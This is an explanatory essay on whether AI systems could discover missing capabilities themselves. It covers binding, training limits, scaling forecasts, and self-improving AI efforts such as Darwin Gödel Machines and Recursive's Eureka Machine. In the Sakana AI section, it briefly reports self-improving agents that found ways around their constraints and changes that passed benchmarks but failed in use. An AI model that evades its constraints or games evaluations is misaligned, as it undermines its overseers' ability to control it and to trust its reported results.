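# Whether AI systems could find their own solutions to the capabilities they lack

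## What a missing capability is, and where a solution could come from

A missing capability is something an AI system cannot do reliably, whatever the cause. The list of missing capabilities changes fast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, points out that leading systems now pass professional exams in law and medicine and write working software, neither of which they could do reliably when ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The same systems still fail at some basic tasks.

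Researchers disagree about who will close the remaining gaps in AI systems' abilities. Some forecasters expect the systems to work out the missing abilities themselves, as evolution and learning did for brains. Others think people must first supply new ideas, above all about how a machine should represent meaning. The computer scientist Ernest Davis listed that problem as unsolved in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019). Judging between these views requires knowing roughly how people build AI systems and what it means to say that a system "cannot" do something, since the word covers several different situations.

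### Networks, weights and training

Almost all current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network consists of many simple units with connections between them. Each unit holds a number, its activation, and each connection has a strength, its weight, which may be positive or negative. To find its own activation, a unit multiplies the activation of every unit that feeds into it by the weight of the connection, adds up the results, and puts the sum through a simple function $f$ that might, for instance, squeeze it into the range from 0 to 1:

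$$a_j = f\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i\Big)$$

Since all the units do much the same sum, what a network can do depends mostly on its weights.

*Connectionism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the example of a network that sorts photographs of faces. A network that reads handwritten digits works the same way. It has one input unit for the brightness of each pixel, ten output units (one for each digit), and layers of "hidden" units in between. The weights start at random values, so the network's first answers are arbitrary. During training, a program gives the network a picture of a 7, compares the ten outputs with the desired ones (high for "7", low for the rest), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have brought the outputs closer to them. After many thousands of rounds, the network may read the training pictures correctly and, if training has gone well,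 new ones too.

People choose three parts of this set-up, called the architecture, the objective and the learning rule. The architecture is how many layers and units the network has and how they are connected. It stays fixed while the weights change. The objective is the quantity that training is meant to raise or lower, which for the digit reader is the mismatch between outputs and correct labels. The learning rule is the procedure that changes the weights. Here it is backpropagation, which traces the error at the outputs back through the layers to work out how far each weight should move. Most leading language models use an architecture called the transformer. Its distinctive part, attention, lets the network draw on some parts of the input more than others as it processes each word.

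Nobody specifies what the hidden units should do. In image networks, the early layers usually come to respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers to combinations of these. The network encodes a 7 as a pattern of activation in its hidden units, and this pattern is called its representation of that 7. In a language model, the representation of a word in its context is a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers.

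### Who gave what to whom

A representation encodes one item, while a representational method is a general way to encode and operate on a class of items, including ones new to the system. The disagreement about human ideas is mainly about methods, and variable binding is the standard example.

Variable binding means keeping track of which item fills which role. "Ann gave Bo the book" and "Bo gave Ann the book" contain the same words, so a system that stores only a list of the words cannot tell them apart. Adding the names of the roles (giver, recipient, gift) to the list does not help, because both sentences have the same roles. The system must also store the pairings, such as Ann with giver and Bo with recipient in the first sentence.

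The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky worked out one way for a network to do this, which *Learning to See Analogies* (2020) describes. Each role and each filler (the thing in the role) has its own pattern of numbers, and the network multiplies the two patterns together. Let Ann be $(1,0)$ and Bo $(0,1)$, and let giver be $(1,0)$ and recipient $(0,1)$. If one just adds the four patterns, both sentences come to $(2,2)$ and the difference is gone. Suppose instead that one multiplies every number in a filler by every number in its role, which gives a small table for each pair, and then adds the tables:

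$$\text{Ann gave Bo: }\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{Bo gave Ann: }\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Now the sentences differ, and one can get the answer back out: multiplying a table by the pattern for giver yields $(1,0)$, Ann, in the first case and $(0,1)$, Bo, in the second. (The book and its role would add a third pair in just the same way.)

Other schemes do the same job. *Training neural networks to encode symbols enables combinatorial generalization* (2019) represents "John loves Mary" with three slots for the items and two separate tables that record which slot fills each position of "loves". An ordinary computer uses memory addresses, and a variable's name points to the place that holds its value.

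These schemes count as methods because they work for any filler. The definition in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016), taken from the psychologist Gary Marcus and colleagues, reflects this by tying a variable to an "arbitrary instantiation". A system that instead learned a separate pattern for every pair of giver and recipient would need 999,000 patterns for 1,000 names, and what it learned about one pair would not help it with another. For this reason, *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) calls for binding that the network can set up on the fly and that leaves the representation of each item intact. Nested structure, as in "Cy said that Ann gave Bo the book", requires more because a whole bound event fills a role inside another.

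### Why a capability may be missing

A system may fail to tell Ann's gift from Bo's because its design cannot express the distinction. If a network's input units only count words, both sentences produce the same input, and therefore the same output, whatever weights training finds. Some limits of this sort are much less obvious. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) recounts Hahn's 2020 proof that a simplified transformer, with a fixed number of layers and attention that picks out a single position at a time, cannot compute parity, which is whether a string of ones and zeros contains an even or an odd number of ones.

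It may also be that suitable weights exist but training does not reach them. Parity is an example of this too, since transformers closer to the ones in use can express it but fail to learn it in practice. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to how easily the answer changes, because flipping any one bit of any string changes its parity. The paper proves that a transformer with randomly drawn weights almost surely computes a function with many long strings on which flipping a single bit rarely or never changes the output. Parity has no such strings, so the weights that compute it take up a vanishing share of all possible settings. The theorem applies only to the random weights from which training starts, but in the paper's experiments the lean towards functions insensitive to single flips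 persisted through training. The transformers did reliably learn to tell whether ones outnumber zeros, where flipping a single bit leaves the answer unchanged for most strings. A learner's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well is called its inductive bias.

Multiplication allows a cleaner comparison, because the same architecture failed with one training method and succeeded with another. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small two-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers. With standard training on questions and answers, it got under 1% of the products right, and a twelve-layer network did no better. The network learned the digits at both ends of the product but never the ones in the middle, which depend on many pairs of input digits at once. The researchers then trained it on examples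 that spelled out the intermediate steps, and gradually deleted these steps until only question and answer remained. This network reached 100% accuracy. The network could also learn without any written steps if the training objective included a term for predicting the running sum.

Both remedies came from people who already knew how to do long multiplication. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty instead to writing the problem as a single row of symbols. A network with 321 parameters is enough when the products of digits are arranged on a two-dimensional grid, where each step is local, but a person also came up with the grid.

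Finally, a system may have the capability and not use it. CLIP, a widely used model that matches images to captions, struggles to choose between "an orange square and a blue triangle" and the caption with the colours swapped. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) reports accuracies of 50% to 56% on three sets of pictures, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers also trained very simple classifiers on CLIP's internal representations to report the colour of a given object. On one of the sets, these were right 96% of the time for images and every time for text, where guessing would score 12%. These scores need some caution, because the classifiers still reached 66% and 85% on encoders trained to ignore the pairing of colours with objects. The results indicate that CLIP's representations contained the pairing, but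 its comparison between image and text did not use it. Adding one linear step on the text side brought a large improvement.

Language models show a milder version. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, examined four models trained only to predict words, all small and old by current standards. In the models' overall representations, "the lawyer saved the author" was closer to "the author saved the lawyer" than to the passive sentence with the same meaning, whereas human similarity ratings followed the meaning. Yet some of the models' attention heads, the components that carry out attention, reliably tracked who was acting on whom. Binding can also be a matter of degree. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) covers nine models of up to 72 billion parameters, which retrieve bound items partly by their position in the text. This works near the beginning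 and end but becomes unreliable in the middle, where the models also need other mechanisms.

A bad test score is consistent with all of these explanations, but they call for very different remedies. If the model can't express a distinction, it needs a new design. If it could express the distinction but training hasn't found it, it needs different data, a different objective or a different learning rule. If it has learned the distinction but doesn't use it, it may need almost no change. Yang (2026) reports in the Stanford thesis *Continually Self-Improving AI* that 1,000 worked examples were enough to turn a pretrained language model into a competitive reasoner. Yang infers that the ability must already have been in the weights, because nobody could learn mathematics from 1,000 questions.

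### Four routes to a solution

A model can gain a missing capability through ordinary training. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) describes a transformer trained to give the value of one variable in a short program. The programs contained lines such as "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", mixed with irrelevant lines, and the architecture had no built-in operation for binding variables to their values. At first the network learned only to answer with a number, and was right about 12% of the time. It then learned a shortcut, favouring the numbers in the first two lines, which raised its accuracy to 56%. Much later in training, accuracy rose to over 99.9% on programs it had not seen. By swapping internal activations between runs, the researchers could follow the value along the chain of variables, which showed that a working method for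 binding had formed in the weights.

Training of this kind cannot produce a solution that the design is unable to express. The design itself has to change, and a program can change it. In architecture search, a program proposes designs, trains them, and keeps those that do best according to an evaluator, which is the test, program or judge that decides which candidate is better. The set of designs the search program can propose is its search space. Yang objects that people define this space in advance, so such methods cannot find a technique outside it.

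Yang prefers research agents, which are AI systems that propose ideas, write the code, run the experiments and read the results. Because the ideas are in ordinary language, the range of possible proposals is far wider. In Yang's own set-up, a language model suggests changes to a training program, other software carries them out, and the model receives the results before its next round of suggestions.

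An AI system could also write or edit a network directly, setting weights or adding parts instead of relying on training. The closest existing technique is knowledge editing, in which researchers locate the weights that store a fact, such as who holds an office, and change only those. Yang notes that this does not scale from single facts to whole bodies of text. A representational method is presumably even harder to insert by hand. Yang's definition of a self-improving AI excludes "manual weight surgery" and counts only improvement that comes from a learning signal.

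### How much of the work did people do?

People contribute to all of these routes. Even a research agent that invents something runs on a model trained on human writing, and it usually works on a problem a person chose. Finding a solution "without human insight" is therefore a matter of degree, and a plain yes or no will mislead. Four questions help show how much a solution depended on human insight, and the digit reader is a simple case to apply them to.

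- Who named the gap? People did. They wanted a machine to read digits and had none that could.
- Who set the objective? People again, by asking for outputs that match the labels, and by writing the labels.
- Who laid out the search space? People chose the architecture, the pixels as input and the ten possible answers. Training could only look among the weight settings of that one network.
- Who judged the result? People collected further pictures, labelled them, and decided what error rate was good enough.

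The answer to all four questions is "people", but no person told the network what a 7 looks like or which strokes separate it from a 1. It learned those features in training. The questions measure how much people set up around a solution, but not how substantial the solution itself is. Wu and colleagues likewise chose the task, the data, the objective and the architecture, and their network learned a general way of following variables to their values.

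## The case that AI systems will find the missing methods themselves

Some people expect networks to keep working out methods as Wu and colleagues' network did, including the ones a mind needs for meaning, structure and memory. In the learning version of this view, a large enough network with enough data will form the missing methods in its weights, roughly as a child's brain does. In the design version, AI systems will take over the work of AI researchers and invent new architectures and learning rules. A person can hold either version without the other. Someone who thinks today's designs will never suffice, for example, may still expect machines to find better ones.

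### A large network and enough data

In June 2022, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander made the case for learning on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He was answering Gary Marcus, who took the mistakes of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 as a sign that they had no model of the world and that more data would not give them one. GPT-2 had about 1 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) and GPT-3 about 100 billion. Alexander put the brain's figure at 100 trillion, an estimate he called irresponsible. By those figures, GPT-2 could reason a little at 100,000 times smaller than the brain, and GPT-3 did noticeably better at 1,000 times smaller. Alexander saw no reason why the improvement had to stop short of human level.

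That argument only keeps the possibility open, but Alexander also draws on the brain for a positive reason to expect new abilities. When one part of a brain dies, another part can usually take over its work, so the differences between areas cannot all be built in. Alexander suggests that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, starts as a poorly differentiated mass of neurons, and that training then gives each area its job, depending on which senses, muscles and other areas it is near. His best example is reading, which has a fairly consistent brain area across readers, although people have not been literate long enough to evolve one.

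Alexander then argues that even logic develops late. The Soviet psychologist Luria told an Uzbek peasant that all bears are white where there is always snow, and that Novaya Zemlya always has snow, then asked what colour the bears there were. The man replied that he had seen only black bears and did not talk about what he had not seen. Alexander concludes that the mind begins with something like pattern prediction, and that people learn formal logic on top of this if they grow up in a culture that practises it. He also put Marcus's test questions to one five-year-old. She got only 73% right, against GPT-3's 63%, though she was not missing any part of the brain that adults have.

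The last premise is Alexander's view that the roughly five million years separating humans from chimpanzees were long enough to enlarge a brain and adjust it a little, but too short for evolution to produce a fundamentally new architecture. If human abilities came mostly from more of the same brain tissue, then a larger artificial network with more data should also develop abilities that nobody built in and that smaller versions lacked. GPT-3 had already shown some of this. According to its makers, it could do three-digit arithmetic and unscramble words, which GPT-2 could not.

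These premises vary in strength. Luria's peasant may have been refusing to take a stranger's word rather than failing at logic. He went on to say that a man of 60 or 80 who had seen a white bear there could be believed, which is reasoning from an "if" to a "then". Plasticity and the reading area are better evidence, but only about how brain areas divide up the work. A patch of cortex that takes up reading might use a way of binding and nesting that all cortex has from birth. Alexander grants that much of the brain is hard-coded, and says only that plasticity makes hard-coding look helpful rather than strictly necessary.

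The argument depends most on the step from chimpanzees to computers. Even if enlarging a chimpanzee's brain was nearly enough to produce a human one, that brain was already the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. The conclusion applies to artificial networks only if they already have whatever made the chimpanzee's brain worth enlarging, and Alexander offers little evidence for this beyond the likeness between two undifferentiated masses of neurons. Greater size also does not always help. Extra layers did not improve Bai and colleagues' multiplication networks, though those networks were too small, and the task too narrow, to settle much about large ones.

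Alexander put himself "close to 50-50" on the theory, and his main complaint was that Marcus treated it as refuted. He added that even if the theory was wrong, language models might do something quite unlike human thought and still be powerful. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat a chess grandmaster would also be able to find chess boring and prefer poetry. Deep Blue, the program that eventually beat one, could not even play checkers. An AI system can therefore gain a capability it lacked without using the method that people use.

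He ended with five forecasts. Three concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), whose definition he left to common agreement. One mentions neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

| Forecast of June 2022 | Probability | Standing in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, a language model based on deep learning is significantly better than the best of 2022, by Marcus's admission | 97% | True in substance; the wording makes Marcus the judge |
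| Before 2030, such a model makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning (it might beat a ten-year-old, for example) | 66% | Open, and probably close |
| What most people agree is AGI descends in some important way from the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | Open: there is no such agreement yet |
| The same, and without a paradigm shift centred on people deliberately adding neurosymbolic systems | 66% | Open |
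| The same, and without any further paradigm shift beyond the bare minimum | 40% | Open |

The first forecast is largely settled. Today's models would probably also beat a ten-year-old on most written questions, but they still fail at some basic tasks, so it remains doubtful that they make "few or no embarrassing errors".

The last three forecasts are nested, so dividing them gives the probability at each step. If AGI descends from deep learning, Alexander's figures imply a 73% chance (66 out of 90) that it needs no deliberate neurosymbolic addition. If it needs none, they imply a 61% chance (40 out of 66) that it needs no other new paradigm. The fourth forecast may be hard to score, because language models already write programs and pass them to ordinary software to run, and people will disagree about whether that counts as neurosymbolic.

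The 40% forecast is more lenient than it sounds. Alexander allowed AGI to differ from the systems of 2022 about as much as those differed from the systems of 2015. The transformer arrived in 2017, so the forecast could allow for another change of that size. He also did not say who would find a new paradigm if one were needed. Only the fourth forecast bears directly on whether people must supply the idea, and it rules out one kind of idea.

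Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, draws on 70 years of AI research to argue that general methods which exploit computation are eventually the most effective, by a large margin. He attributes this to the falling price of computing. Researchers mostly work as if their computing power were fixed, which leaves their own knowledge of the problem as almost the only thing they can add. Adding it helps for a while, but in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computing power becomes available, and search and learning make better use of it. Sutton finds this pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and recommends building in only "meta-methods", which discover complexity for themselves.

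This is a strong argument against giving a machine somebody's theory of meaning, but a weaker argument that people can stop having ideas. Backpropagation and the transformer are general methods that use computation well, and people invented both. Sutton's history shows that human ideas of this kind tend to last, but people still have to find the meta-methods. In the design version of the view, machines would find those too.

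### Machines that design better machines

The idea is about as old as AI research. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to a 1951 text by Alan Turing, who described how computers might learn and improve their own abilities, and to a 1959 paper by the British statistician I. J. Good. People usually cite a later version, from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

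Good's argument assumes that the machine already exists, and he did not think people could build it without new ideas. To design one, he wrote, they would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. Most of the paper is about this problem, with sections on representations of meaning, on recall and on "cell assemblies", which are groups of neurons that come to act together because activity strengthens the connections between them. Good took the theory of cell assemblies from the psychologist Donald Hebb and modified it. He had little doubt that an ultraintelligent machine would need to embody both meaning and memory. So in the founding text of the design version, people have to solve meaning and memory before the machine takes over. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes Good's incorrect prediction that such a machine would, more likely than not, be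 built within the twentieth century.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, has worked since the 1980s on a way to start from something much simpler. In the digit reader, backpropagation is outside the network and never changes. Schmidhuber's self-referential network of 1993 has extra outputs that select its own connections and change their weights, including the weights that control those changes, so the network can also learn its learning rule. His Gödel machine of 2003 applies the idea to a whole program. It may rewrite any part of its own code, even the part that searches for rewrites, but only once it has proved that the rewrite will lead to more reward than further searching would. People write the reward and the axioms for the proofs. Nobody knows how to get such proofs for programs of any practical size.

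The computer scientist Jeff Clune models his approach on evolution instead of relying on proofs. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) contrasts two paths to general AI. On the manual path, researchers discover each building block of intelligence and then combine them. Clune's "very partial" table of candidates has nearly 60 entries, including writeable memory, planning, causal reasoning and attention. Nobody knows how many more there are, or which variant of each is right. Combining the blocks may be harder than finding them, because a block that works well with some blocks can fail with others. The most ambitious combinations Clune knew of had between six and thirteen blocks.

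On the other path, people build an AI-generating algorithm, which learns as much of this as possible by itself. Clune prefers this path for two reasons. First, researchers in the field have typically programmed a solution by hand, then let a program learn how to combine hand-made parts, and finally let it learn everything. In computer vision, for example, people designed the detectors for edges and textures by hand until about 2012, and programs have learned them since. Second, the approach has already worked once, when Darwinian evolution, an unintelligent process, produced the human mind.

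An AI-generating algorithm would have three parts, which Clune calls pillars.

The architecture pillar is a search for the architectures that learn best, run as an outer loop around ordinary training. Clune points out that evolution produced animal brains with many different, carefully arranged modules rather than a uniform mass. He finds designing such a system by hand daunting and expects growing computing power to make it possible to search for one. His point about modules fits poorly with Alexander's premise, though both men reach optimistic conclusions.

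The learning pillar does the same for the learning rule. In one family of methods, the rule stays fixed, and an outer loop looks for starting weights from which a network can learn any new task in a few steps. In the other, the outer loop trains a recurrent network, which feeds its activations back into itself. The weights stay fixed during a new task, and the network learns through changes in its activations. A recurrent network can in principle carry out any computation, so it could contain any learning rule, including ones better than any that people know. Clune's group has also tried giving networks other components, such as connections whose strength changes during a task or neurons that switch learning on and off elsewhere in the network. In small networks on simple problems, the switching neurons stopped new skills from overwriting old ones.

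The environment pillar generates the tasks that agents learn from, and Clune thinks it is the hardest and least understood of the pillars. Programs that play against themselves face steadily harder opponents, but self-play at Go will never produce an agent that can drive or write poetry, because the world around the players doesn't change. A program that generates new worlds also needs an objective, and selecting for high scores on an intelligence test would fail. Nobody could breed intelligence from bacteria by selecting those that do best on IQ tests, because the test gives no signal until something with roughly a child's mind exists. Selecting for the score may also lead the search in the wrong direction. One program that Clune mentions avoids this by producing a growing set of new mazes, each of which at least one agent can solve.

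If this worked, people would not have to notice that a system lacked lasting memory, for example, or know what a solution looked like. They would still choose the materials, various settings of the search and, above all, what the generator of worlds should aim for, which Clune calls one of the key open questions. Evolution is real evidence for the approach, but he admits that it used "unfathomable amounts of computation" and that nobody knows how to get the same result with less. He thought, with high uncertainty, that AI-generating algorithms were more likely than the manual path to reach general AI first, but he expected the manual path to produce better systems in the near to middle term. The language models that came to lead the field do not fit either path very well, since people designed the transformer and wrote the text it learns from, but nobody assembled dozens of separate building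 blocks.

### What Sakana AI and Recursive set out to do

By 2026, two companies had made the design version their business. Both use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for a process in which an AI system improves AI systems and the improved ones continue the work. Companies use the term loosely. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that some count any contribution by AI to the next model, while others count only a process that runs without people.

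Sakana AI, a Tokyo company founded in 2023, opened a laboratory for AI self-improvement in June 2026. Schmidhuber is the company's chief scientific adviser and is involved with the laboratory, according to Sakana AI's *Company Info*. In four phases described in *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, Sakana AI plans to build models designed for agents from the start, use them to automate research, have the agents write and check the code of their own underlying architectures, and finally make the results available to countries without huge data centres. Sakana AI argues that evolution produced human thought under tight limits on resources, and that self-improvement can likewise run on modest computing power.

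Sakana AI had more results to show than most. Over two years, it and its partners had published work including a training method that a language model discovered, agents that rewrite their own code, and an automated research system described in *Nature* in March 2026. The self-rewriting agents, called Darwin Gödel Machines, are named after Schmidhuber's design, but they replace its proofs with tests and keep a growing collection of variants. They change the program around a language model, not the model's weights. All of this work belongs to the earlier phases of the company's plan. The Decoder's *Sakana AI bets AI that improves itself can break the compute arms* calls the plan plausible but reports no proof yet that self-improving systems can substitute for large data centres. Sakana AI also reports failures, including changes that passed benchmarks and then failed in use, and agents that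 found ways around their constraints.

Recursive, a US company with Clune among its co-founders, emerged publicly in May 2026 with $650 million and a claim to the "fastest path to superintelligence". The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million to build self-improving* notes that it had published no concrete technical results by then. *Recursive Superintelligence*, by its investor GV, relies on Clune's old argument that biology is living proof that the approach can work. In the interview *AI that improves itself indefinitely*, chief executive Richard Socher said that asking an AI to make something better is "just improvement", and that recursive self-improvement requires automating the whole process of having, carrying out and validating research ideas. He also wants the system to develop a sense of its own shortcomings, so that it could identify what it lacks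 itself.

In July 2026, Amazon published the announcement *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI*. In it, Recursive says that its system set records on three benchmarks and beat a human leaderboard record that had taken two years to build up. One benchmark was a speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The AI company Prime Intellect ran 153 autonomous attempts at a related speedrun. It says in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* that it has no strong conviction that methods from such contests carry over to real training.

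In October came Flint, a programming model small enough for a laptop. Socher said that AI had made and improved almost every aspect of how it was built, according to Infobae's *Una startup liberó un modelo de IA que habría sido construido casi* (2026). The company also says that a small team built it in under four months with the help of its own research agent, the "Eureka Machine". The three examples Recursive gave are informative:

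- The system began with a design of 35 billion parameters and tried variations until it settled on one of 40 billion, of which only 2.5 billion are active for any one word.
- It cut the numerical precision of the output layer to save memory, an unusual choice, and then added a training stage in which the compressed model learns from the more precise version.
- It wrote faster code for Apple's and Nvidia's chips.

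If the account is right, that is a lot of skilled engineering to automate, though the benchmark scores are the company's own. But each example adjusts a kind of design or technique that people already had, and none is a new representational method, such as a new way to bind variables or keep a lasting memory. It is also unclear how much of the work people still do. A researcher who was about to join OpenAI told Der Spiegel (2026) that humans still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results.

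### How long the next big idea might take

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Alexander argued that even if the sceptics are right that today's language models cannot become AGI without a new paradigm, that paradigm might still come very soon. He listed the landmarks on the way to current models: neural networks (1950s), the multi-layer perceptron (an early network with hidden layers, 1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots trained on human feedback (2022), and models that reason in written steps before they answer (2024). He then applied Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something can be expected to last about as long as it already has.

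His figures follow from a simple formula. If the last comparable advance came $T$ years ago, then

$$P(\text{still waiting after } t \text{ more years}) = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

The reasoning is that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between two advances, so there is a 25% chance that it falls in the last quarter. The transformer is nine years old. If today is in the last quarter, those nine years make up at least three quarters of the gap, and the next advance is at most three years away. Deep learning is sixteen years old, so the same calculation gives a 25% chance of the next advance within five years and four months, which Alexander rounds to five. He observes that this is about as soon as people who believe in language models expect AGI anyway.

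There is also a 25% chance that today falls in the first quarter of the gap, in which case an advance like the transformer is at least 27 years away, and one like deep learning at least 48. Alexander mentions this heavy tail only briefly. He is arguing against the claim that AGI is too far off to worry about, and a one-in-four chance of an early advance is enough to rebut that claim, though it doesn't make an early date likely.

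A good deal depends on which advance starts the clock.

| Last comparable advance | Years ago | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in written steps, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

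Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks AGI may come from deep learning but not from language models, so 2017 is a reasonable starting date on his view. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, which suggests a starting date of 2010 or earlier. Someone who thinks the missing idea is how to represent meaning could object that nothing on the list solved that problem. On that view, the search began in the 1950s, and the chance of success takes more than twenty years to reach 25%.

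The list is also debatable. It leaves out backpropagation, which became widely known in 1986 and which all the later entries depend on. The importance of an advance is easier to see afterwards. In 2017 the transformer was a better way to translate text, and few people would have put it on a list like this one. An equally important idea may already exist, which would help Alexander's case. But the formula gives the wait for only the next large advance, and AGI might need several, which weakens the case.

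The list offers one test of the rule. In 1976 the multi-layer perceptron was nine years old, as the transformer is now, and the rule would have given a 25% chance of a comparable advance by 1979. That advance, deep learning, came in 2010. The rule gives a 21% chance of a wait at least that long, so the case does not refute it, but it does show that very long waits are not unusual under the rule.

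Alexander expects faster progress than the rule predicts. He concedes that the easy discoveries may be gone, but says that fields attract more researchers over time, which usually keeps the interval between advances about constant. Suppose each advance takes four times as much work as the one before. If the number of researchers doubles every five years, it quadruples in ten, and advances keep coming about ten years apart. If the number stops growing, each interval is four times as long as the last. So the interval stays constant as long as the number of researchers grows as fast as the work each advance requires, and Alexander gives no measurement of either.

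Alexander's own list does not settle the matter. The intervals between entries shrink from 43 years to seven, five and two, which suggests acceleration, but the entries for 2022 and 2024 are ways to train and use transformers, and lists usually divide recent history more finely than the distant past. The transformer came seven years after deep learning. Nine years have now passed since the transformer, while the number of AI researchers grew at what he calls an "unprecedented pace".

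He also expects little delay once the idea exists. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he attributes most of that time to scaling up, and the data centres are now ready. This assumes that the next method will run well on machines built for the present one. He adds that if scaling stalls, laboratories will try the proposals they already have and progress will resume after a few months, which assumes that one of those proposals is the right one.

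People made all the advances on the list, so the formula extrapolates the pace of human research. Alexander accounts for machines only by remarking that growth in research will speed up once AIs can contribute. The futurist Naam tried to measure that contribution in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, written in September 2026. He estimates that the loop by which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he still expects very fast progress and allows that he could be wrong. The Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun told the Los Angeles Times that attempts to have models train and improve new AI systems had so far brought minor improvements and no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute and thinks the whole effort is a terrible idea, told the same paper that companies are now much closer to those leaps.

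## The case that people must supply the missing ideas

Other researchers think those leaps will have to come from people, because nobody yet understands what is missing well enough to have a machine search for it. In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Ernest Davis named three barriers to human-level AI: nobody knew how to give computers basic common sense, nobody knew how to represent the meaning of language or of what a computer sees, and there was no good theory of learning. He did not think the field was aimed at these problems. It was moving toward end-to-end learning, in which a single network learns to get from raw input to final answer without people designing the steps in between. Davis expected the field to need a major turnaround and then decades of further work, and he would have been surprised to see human-level ability across the board within 50 years.

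Alexander partly agrees, at least about the field's direction. He wrote on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026 that the leading laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while larger language models keep improving. But Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) describes researchers who are already betting on neurosymbolic AI, learning from reward alone, and "world models", which predict how a situation will change.

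### Meaning, intentions and symbols

The psychologist Steven Pinker gave an example of a missing representation in 2022. He argued that people use language mainly to express and perceive intentions, while GPT-3 only extrapolated text and had no way to take an intention in or put one out. He thought this was why nobody used GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show how well it could fake one. To build a system that handled intentions, he argued, people would first have to think hard about how to represent them, and that kind of thinking "went out of style in AI" when deep learning took over.

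People now use language models for both. Much of the change came when laboratories began to train models on human ratings of their answers. Nobody designed a representation of intentions for this. The raters preferred answers that did what the user had asked, and training made such answers more likely. So Pinker had a point that extrapolating text was the wrong goal, and people did have to intervene. But they changed the objective and left the network to learn the representation.

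Pinker also separated the question of whether GPT-3 works like a human mind from that of how to build better AI. GPT-3 was trained on about half a trillion words, which he equated to 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children get pretty good at language after three years. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't learn as a child does, but weaker evidence about what such a model could eventually do, since it might reach the same abilities by a different method, as Deep Blue did at chess.

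In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, his 2022 reply to Alexander, Gary Marcus denied ever having called the scaling of networks refuted, but he took the failures of very large models as evidence that researchers should try something else. He gave a 90% chance that AI needs a paradigm shift, and an 80% chance that symbol manipulation has to be one component. Symbol manipulation means applying rules to explicit symbols, whatever they stand for. He gave a less than 20% chance that scaling up the existing kinds of network would be enough for AGI with reliable reasoning.

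Marcus put the chance that a shift is needed at 90% and the chance that one is needed and involves symbols at 80%. He compared these with 60% and 34% for Alexander, which Marcus got by subtracting Alexander's forecasts from 100%. The 34% overstates Alexander's belief in symbols, because it includes the cases in which AGI doesn't descend from deep learning at all. The two disagree more about what new idea is needed than about whether one is needed. Marcus's figures imply that if a shift is needed, there is an 89% chance (80 out of 90) that it involves symbols. He conceded that he might be right that a shift is needed but wrong that it involves symbols.

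Others shared Marcus's view. Andrey Kurenkov, then a doctoral student at Stanford, put the chance that AI needs a paradigm shift at nearly 100%, because GPT-3 had no external memory. BIG-bench, a large set of tests with 442 authors, had just found that some abilities improved as models grew and others did not, and concluded that those that did not would require new approaches.

### A different objective, or a different learner

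Yann LeCun shares Marcus's doubts about scaling but rejects his neurosymbolic remedy. Scientific American reports that LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn, and quotes Sutton's view that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake". LeCun instead proposes a different architecture with a different objective, which he describes in an interview (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*).

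His argument begins with prediction. A language model can give a probability to every possible next word, because there are only so many words. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, and much of the detail in a frame can't be predicted from the earlier frames. Training a network to get every pixel right is therefore a poor way to teach it how the world works. Scientists avoid this problem by ignoring some of the detail, as when they predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without tracking the position and speed of each molecule.

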